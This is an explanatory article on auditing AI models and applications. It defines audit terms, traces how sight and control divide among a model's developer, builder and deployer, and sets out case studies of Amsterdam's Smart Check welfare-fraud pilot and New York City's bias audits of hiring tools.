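# Auditing general-purpose AI models and auditing deployed AI applications

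## What an AI audit is, and who stands between a model and the people it affects

An AI audit examines an AI system, or an organisation that builds or uses one, against criteria fixed beforehand, and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. The practice borrows from older ones such as auditing company accounts, inspecting food and certifying products. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it with the American car industry, where one federal agency checks vehicles against safety standards and another checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish, neither of which buyers could easily check for themselves.

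Early AI audits mostly examined tools built for one task, such as ranking job applicants or flagging welfare claims for investigation. Many newer products are built on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and be used in many products. Large language models, which produce text, are the usual example. Often one company trains the model, a second builds a product on it, and a third uses that product on its customers, patients or staff. To find out why the product failed, an auditor may need records from all three.

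### The parts of an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists uses ranging from journalists testing a system without inside access to a company's own staff checking it before release. In the stricter sense, an independent examiner uses evidence to assess something against criteria and reports a conclusion.

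The object of an audit is the thing it examines. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two international standards bodies, allows the object to be almost anything, including a product, process, claim, person or whole organisation. The choice matters because a pass covers only the object. For example, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) sets requirements for the firms that certify a company's AI management system, which is roughly its internal rules and procedures for handling AI. Such a certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it is not a finding on how any particular chatbot answers.

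Criteria are the conditions that the object must meet. Lam and colleagues want them precise enough for an auditor to decide each one on evidence the auditor can obtain, and ISO/IEC's vocabulary requires that they exist before the audit starts. For example, "The chatbot must pass the conversation to a person whenever a customer mentions a medical need" is precise enough, while "The chatbot must be helpful" is not. Criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, points out that a company may promise very little, and that confirming an empty promise has little value. It proposes adding regulations and industry best practice to the criteria.

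An auditor can run the tests, which is called direct assessment, or check how well the company ran them, which is called indirect verification. Lam and colleagues, who audit hiring tools themselves, prefer verification, partly because an auditor who ran the tests would be reviewing their own work. That argument has some force, but verification also suits large clients and busy auditors, and Lam and colleagues say that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping.

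The examiner must be independent, which ISO/IEC defines as free from the control or authority of the party examined. The audit ends with a report of its conclusion, which states at least whether the object met the criteria. Lam and colleagues would require some version of the report to be public, even if part of it must stay private to protect the company's security or trade secrets.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and a company's own review

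An evaluation is a test of what a model or application does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual method, in which researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses for capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or bad behaviour, such as lying. Suppose testers put 1,000 billing questions to a chatbot and it answers 930 correctly. That measurement becomes part of an audit when somebody compares it with a requirement, say 95 per cent, and reports that the chatbot fell short.

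In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Because the wording allows either, a company could keep its pledge by hiring evaluators who report what they find without judging it against a standard.

In red-teaming, testers act as hostile users and try to make the system misbehave. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a week without one is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a system accepts far more possible inputs than testers can ever try (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

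Companies also review their own systems, and often call this an internal audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, say these reviews help staff find and correct faults before release. Outsiders have little trust in the reviews, partly because companies conduct them differently and seldom publish the results.

"Assurance" is a broader term than any of these. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, so an audit is one of several ways to provide assurance. Usage varies here too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process behind it, on the grounds that "audit" sounds punitive.

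### First, second and third parties

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a first-party check is one that the provider of the object being checked makes. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a hospital testing software before buying it or a consumer group acting for buyers. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the object's provider and has no user's interest in it. The vocabulary still counts a check as first-party when the provider brings in a consultant and controls the work.

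Writers on AI often use the same terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses "second-party" for an evaluator under contract to the company. Cen and Alur call an independent auditor hired by the company "external" and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others the company did not hire. A firm that a developer hires to test its model, and that is free to reach its own verdict, is therefore a third party under ISO/IEC, a second party in *FLARE-AI* and an external auditor for Cen and Alur. The ISO/IEC definition is the most useful for comparing cases because it depends on control, so payment can be recorded separately.

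Auditors can also have ties to AI companies that don't involve payment. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, said in one of its reports that it takes no money from AI companies, but that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products still give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

### Three instruments

Lifecycle testing checks whether a system works as intended at each stage, from design and data through building and trial to live use and retirement, and whether it still does after a change. The system's builders or users normally do this testing themselves. It produces test results, records of known faults and, ideally, repairs.

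An independent audit is narrower. Someone outside the organisation assesses whether a particular object meets specified criteria, often using records from lifecycle testing, and gives a verdict with reasons.

In a human-rights impact assessment, assessors consult the people affected to determine which rights a system may harm, how severely, and what the company or public body should do about it. Lam and colleagues distinguish these assessments from audits because they produce a ranked list of risks rather than a pass or fail. The organisation concerned usually carries out or commissions the assessment. Governments have made simpler versions compulsory. Cen and Alur describe a Canadian rule that requires federal bodies to answer 51 questions on risk and 34 on reducing it before they put an automated decision system into use.

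All of these work best when the assessor knows what the system is for. The EU's AI Act calls this the "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use as well as the task. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its fitness for a variety of later applications. An assessor studying a welfare tool can interview claimants, but when a developer releases a general-purpose model, nobody can yet list the people it will affect.

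### One chatbot, four parties

Suppose an electricity supplier puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer who has fallen behind on her bills asks whether she can pay in instalments.

The developer trained the model that the application runs on. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model handles its training data well. The developer chose that data, holds the weights and may have written a first layer of standing instructions. According to *Position is Power* (2025), the developer's instructions usually take precedence over those of the company that sets up the application, which take precedence over anything the user types.

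A software firm, the application builder, turned the model into a customer-service product. EU law calls the builder a "downstream provider". The builder wrote instructions such as "discuss only energy bills", connected the model to the supplier's documents, added filters and designed the chat window. It sends text to the model and gets text back. Its knowledge of the model itself depends largely on what the developer chooses or has to disclose, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that this information is limited even under the EU's current rules.

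The electricity supplier is the deployer, the party that uses the application with its own customers. It provides the tariffs and account records, customers hold it responsible for the outcome, and it can take the chatbot off the website within hours.

One company can fill several of these roles, and its role can change with what it does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a firm becomes the legal provider of someone else's system if it puts that system to a new use that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as hiring. The original provider must then cooperate with the firm, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the system to high-risk use.

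Where the developer keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet, sight and control usually divide along these lines:

| | Developer | Application builder | Deployer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds and changes them | No sight; can switch to another model | No sight | No sight |
| Training data | Chooses it | A summary at most | A summary at most | A summary at most |
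| Instructions | Writes the top layer | Writes the product's layer | May adjust some settings | Types her own requests |
| Connected data | No control | Designs the connection | Owns and corrects the records | Sees her own account |
| Conversation logs | Those its servers keep, within the contract | Usually sees them | Sees what the product displays | Sees her own conversation |
| Complaints | Hears of few | Hears what the deployer passes on | Receives them | Makes them |

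Publishing a model's weights changes the first row of the table, but most of the other rows stay the same. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that an auditor can study an open model in detail and still know nothing about the software around it.

Now suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the customer that she cannot pay in instalments. She would see the same answer whether the model had invented a rule, the supplier's document was out of date, or an instruction to keep answers short had led the model to omit the exception that applied to her.

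Sometimes an AI application fails even though no single part is at fault. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, a separate AI service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about him, though he was only having a bad day. Tests of the model alone would miss this failure, and tests of the finished chatbot might catch it without revealing the cause. Neumann and Singh rely on constructed examples and a survey of existing audits, so they show that neither kind of test may be enough to both detect and explain such failures, but not how common the failures are.

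Because of this dependence, Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. They accept that auditing the developer cannot replace checks where the model is used. One attempt to combine both is a proposal to audit the developer, the model and the application as three linked layers.

Finding the cause of a harm is also separate from remedying it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing the next one. The electricity supplier can stop the chatbot and refund the customer. If the fault lies in the model, the supplier cannot repair the model, and its influence on the developer depends a good deal on how large a customer it is.

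### What the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor can give a system inputs and see its outputs, as any chatbot user can. White-box access adds the weights, the activity inside the model as it processes a request, and the ability to train the model further and see what changes. Casper and colleagues place "grey-box" access between the two, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from this scale and covers documents, source code, training data, the company's own test results and details of how people use the system.

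Each of these labels is incomplete unless it names what the auditor can access. An auditor can have all of the builder's code but only black-box access to the model, and full access to the model doesn't include access to the supplier's complaints file.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it exposes no trade secrets, works on any kind of model, and reveals behaviour that is certainly the system's own. They concede that it cannot settle whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues also treat black-box access as a minimum, but they stress its limits, because an auditor who sees only the final answer cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Researchers have since tried to measure how much further kinds of access help. In practice, auditors often have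 to accept whatever access the company offers. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance firms in Britain named lack of access to information as a barrier to their work. The roadmap attributes companies' reluctance to commercial secrecy, other priorities and uncertainty about what an auditor needs.

### Questions to put to any audit

An audit of a welfare model and an audit of an AI company can look like different activities altogether. The same questions make them comparable:

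- What did the auditor examine: a model, an application, an organisation, or a set of documents about one of these?
- Who carried out the examination, for whom, and who paid or controlled the examiner?
- Against what criteria did the examiner judge it, and who chose them?
- What access did the examiner have, to which parts of the chain, and for how long?
- Who could fix what the examiner found, and did that party receive the findings?

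## A welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam developed for its own use

The city of Amsterdam was the developer, application builder and deployer of Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for city investigators to examine. City staff supplied the data, trained the model, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. Most of the detail here comes from two of their accounts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the data analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is a republished MIT Technology Review article based on interviews.

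### Purpose and contractors

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to a projection in one internal document, the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year. Applicants who receive too much have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing this debt, more than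 catching fraudsters, as the aim.

City officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The government resigned over it in 2021.

City employees built the model. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the project under a €35,000 contract, and Paul de Koning, a consultant to the city, managed the live pilot. The city estimated its other costs at about €500,000.

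### Training data and choice of model

The data scientists trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can indicate ethnic background. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

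The training data had two weaknesses. The labels recorded what city staff had concluded in the past, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had treated one group more harshly, the model could learn the same bias. The mix of cases was also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the manual process had flagged only about 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients.

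### Tests on past applications

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications it had received between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

To judge fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear that burden equally. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones.

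Other measures produced different results for the same model. It flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch applicants, the kind of comparison made in New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. Among people with nothing wrong in their applications, it flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, 40 per cent of the time compared with 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

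These conflicts arise whenever the groups have different underlying rates. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in one group need investigating and 50 of every 100 in another, and the model flags half of those who need it and 30 per cent of those who don't in each group. It will flag 30 people rightly and 12 wrongly in the first group, and 25 rightly and 15 wrongly in the second. A flag is therefore wrong 29 per cent of the time in the first group and 38 per cent in the second, even though the model's error rates are the same for both. The Amsterdam figures imply a similar gap in underlying rates, with about 60 per cent of non-Dutch and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants labelled investigation-worthy. Caseworkers supplied the labels, so some of that gap may reflect bias.

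The city then reweighted the training data, correcting only for nationality. Among past cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among cases with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and a high score, without making nationality an input.

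The city also checked its caseworkers for the same kind of bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The results at each stage were as follows:

| Stage | Applications | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Past manual decisions | Dutch more often | Women more often |
| Original model | Past applications, 2021–22 | Non-Dutch about 30% more often; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men 14% more often |
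| Reweighted model | Earlier data | About equal | Men still more often |
| Live pilot | 1,582 new applications, 2023 | Dutch more often | Women 22% more often |

Reweighting succeeded by the measure the city had chosen, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had not examined that gap, and Lighthouse found it later.

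### Outside review and the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city on welfare policy, and staff first presented Smart Check to them in late 2021.

Members of the Participation Council objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the processing of so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, calling the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

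Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting itself. He wrote that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that these would be hard to detect.

In spring 2023 the city listed Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public government database, under the title *Researchworthiness*. It said there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff. The city had only its pre-pilot tests as evidence. The entry, last changed in September 2025, is now marked "out of use" but still lists both advantages.

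### The live pilot

The pilot lasted from April to August 2023, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, though Lighthouse puts the start in June. The fullest account of the procedure is *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), by a Leiden legal scholar who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission. It reports that the city told applicants about the model on the application form and allowed them to opt out, but nobody did. The model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, or 26 per cent. Staff then worked through a six-question checklist, meant to stop them from simply accepting the score, before deciding whether to send a flagged case to an enforcement specialist.

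Unlike the earlier tests, the pilot used new applications, and its flags had consequences. The bias also changed direction. The original model had wrongly flagged more men and more people without Dutch nationality, whereas the pilot model wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals. Lighthouse attributes the large number of wrong flags to a threshold set too low, probably because the model was trained on data in which problem cases were so common. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but Lighthouse had no similarly simple explanation for the reversal of the bias.

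Chance may explain part of the 22 per cent gap between women and men in wrongful flags. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, the gap would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. That fits the city's conclusion that its bias analysis was inconclusive, and it gives some support to de Koning, who wanted about 12 more months of testing. It also means that a short pilot could not have shown the model to be fair.

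The accounts disagree about whether Smart Check outperformed caseworkers. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was no better at picking the right cases. According to Çapkurt and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model was more effective than the manual process and produced fewer false positives. The MIT Technology Review article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the manual process, which left the city nothing to compare it with. Çapkurt's account fits Lighthouse's better because it describes staff checking applications after the model had sorted them. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, which is weak evidence for either side.

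In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council backed the decision the following April.

### Three frameworks for lifecycle testing

Amsterdam relied on an audit framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit and on several impact assessments, including one on human rights. Three better-known frameworks help show which checks the city made and which it missed.

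Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before launch:

- **Scoping:** auditors examine the intended use and ask whom it could harm.
- **Mapping:** they identify the people involved and interview them about how the system is being built.
- **Artefact collection:** they gather documents such as descriptions of the training data and the model's known limits.
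- **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection:** they compare the results with the organisation's principles and plan repairs, or advise against launch.

Amsterdam did something close to each of the first four stages. It was weakest at reflection, because the Participation Council had rejected the project's premise and the city responded mainly by changing the model's inputs. Even a thorough audit of this kind would have ended before the pilot, so it would have missed the reversal of the bias there.

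The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers that later stage. Published in January 2023, it is voluntary and has four functions. "Govern", which applies throughout, assigns responsibility for risks. "Map" establishes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it affects. "Measure" covers testing, first under conditions similar to actual use and again during operation. "Manage" covers deciding whether to proceed, treating risks and having the means to switch the system off. Amsterdam's training data was very different from the conditions of actual use, but the city kept measuring during the pilot and switched the model off.

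The certification firms mentioned earlier assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to the organisation as a whole. It requires a policy on AI, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. Its list of controls covers testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The standard came out in December 2023, a month after Amsterdam stopped the pilot, so the city could not have used it.

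None of the three sets a limit on how much bias is acceptable, and Amsterdam did not settle on a workable limit either. Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so no model or group of caseworkers could have met the alderman's condition. A usable criterion would have specified the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it.

### One body in control

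Because the city held every part of the system, it could trace a biased result to the training data, change the weights and test again without a supplier's help. The electricity supplier in the chatbot example could only switch its product off. The city could also compare the model's results with caseworkers' records, and it could end the pilot without breaking a contract or waiting for a new version.

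Amsterdam's control over the model made outside scrutiny possible. After a public records request, the city gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports the code, several versions of the model and its documentation. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that it knows of. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have returned false numbers. They saw no sign that it did, but the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

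The drawback was that the city also judged its own work. Its employees labelled the training cases and decided whether each flag in the pilot was right, and outside reviewers could only advise. Elected members of the city council learned of the pilot in the month the city planned to start it. The Participation Council no longer exists because the city council withdrew the ordinance it was based on, following a proposal dated 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The withdrawal may have had nothing to do with Smart Check, but the model's most persistent critics depended on the city for their position.

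### Did the process work, or was the idea wrong?

The process arguably worked, since the city tested the model, published what it was doing, ran a pilot on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were poor. It also learned that its caseworkers were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regrets that the city then simply went back to relying on them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

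De Zwart thinks the city should never have developed the model, even though it used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, because past data cannot show how a particular person will behave. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues against such systems in general. Governments have no reliable record of who committed fraud, it argues, so they train models on stand-ins such as honest mistakes in applications, and historical data will direct suspicion at groups that already face discrimination. Amnesty also does not accept a comparison with random selection as proof that a system works, and wants governments to show that acting on the predictions brings the social benefit they promised.

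The pilot cannot settle this disagreement. Fair results on past applications did not carry over to new ones, which is a reason not to trust such tests alone. But the Participation Council questioned whether finding a small number of irregularities justified profiling every applicant, and that objection would have stood even if the pilot had gone well. Safeguards may not answer that objection. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study of benefit recipients in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly.

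Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that its members, who objected to profiling, had always called the manual process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

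## Yearly bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who screen job applicants with software to have an independent auditor measure the software's effect by race and sex every year, and to publish the figures. The employer is responsible for the audit even though it has usually leased the software from a vendor and has no access to the training data or the model's inner workings. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

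New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets the basic duties. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) after two rounds of public comment.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. That output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the department's rule, it does so only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. The law therefore does not cover a recruiter who gives the score and the interview equal weight.

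Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit, depending on how their staff treat the score. Applicants cannot see how staff treat it.

The audit requirement covers screening at any stage once a person has applied for a particular job. It doesn't cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't applied. The job must be tied to an office in the city, though it can be remote or only partly based there.

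Employers and employment agencies are responsible for the audits. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers to common questions, confirms that a tool's vendor is not responsible for an audit, although it may arrange one for its customers. Wright and colleagues explain this choice partly by the fact that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

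### The auditor and the published results

An auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. In practice, an ordinary audit fee does not disqualify an auditor, since employers and vendors do the hiring. The department does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. Newer laws on audits of frontier AI companies set their own conditions for independence.

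The audit must be no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool. The employer posts a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group. It also gives the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes this as a right to opt out, but the rule does not require employers to offer an alternative.

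The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Selection rate, scoring rate and impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool, or the employer using it, moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the department's sample table, 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent) advance, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and about 0.98 for women.

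Some tools score every applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The auditor calculates these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

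In American employment practice, people usually judge an impact ratio by the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, warned that a tool could meet the rule and still be unlawful, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*. Courts often look at statistical significance instead.

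The two tests can disagree in either direction. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is low, at 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is high, at 0.9, but chance almost certainly cannot explain the gap.

New York adopted the ratio but set no threshold. The department's second example, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published such a table would meet the audit requirement, and Local Law 144 would not require it to change or drop the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a different city agency handles those claims.

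Local Law 144 sets criteria for the audit procedure, such as how recent the audit must be and what its summary must contain, but none for the tool's results. A New York bias audit is therefore closer to an independent evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense, which Lam and colleagues call a criterion audit.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Suppose employers A and B lease the same tool from one vendor, and an auditor combines their records.

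| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.50, for women |
| Both together | 180 of 600 (30%) | 220 of 600 (36.7%) | 0.82, for men |

At B, women are half as likely as men to advance. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 500. Yet in the combined figures women do better than men, and no ratio falls below 0.8.

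The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A selects half of its applicants and B a sixth, while two-thirds of the women applied to A and two-thirds of the men to B, so the pooled rates mostly reflect where people applied.

New York City's rule lets an employer rely on a bias audit that uses other employers' data, and publish the pooled results, if it has given the auditor the data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. The exception for new users makes sense because they have no records, but the first condition is much broader than it needs to be. In one example from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer has three years of data, enough for its own audit, but may still rely on a pooled audit if it gives the auditor those data. The employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

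Pooling helps employers with few applicants. An employer with 60 applicants, spread over 14 combinations of race and sex, would get almost meaningless figures from its own data. Employers with many applicants don't have this problem, so a rule could require them to publish their own figures beside the pooled ones.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find and often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses.

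### How many employers publish audits

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

Student investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send by email.

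A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden an audit it should have published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

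Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios are below 0.8, but employers have a motive to withhold bad results. A low ratio could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fine. In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios in two demographic areas before their search began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

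### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year, up to early November 2024, collecting reports. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. There is no central register, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The team found a later report for only 13 of the 25 from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

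In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of 9 in 386, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53 per cent. The later collection is also larger.

Missing demographic data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a tool selects *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

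Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it had selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 60 per cent and the ratio 1.2.

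By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants of unknown race or sex are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still high for a document meant to reassure the public. The department does not let auditors guess race or sex from names or with software. But auditors could publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown race, which would narrow the range of possible ratios without identifying anyone.

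The scoring rate is also a weak measure, because employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men. Women would then advance at a quarter of the men's rate.

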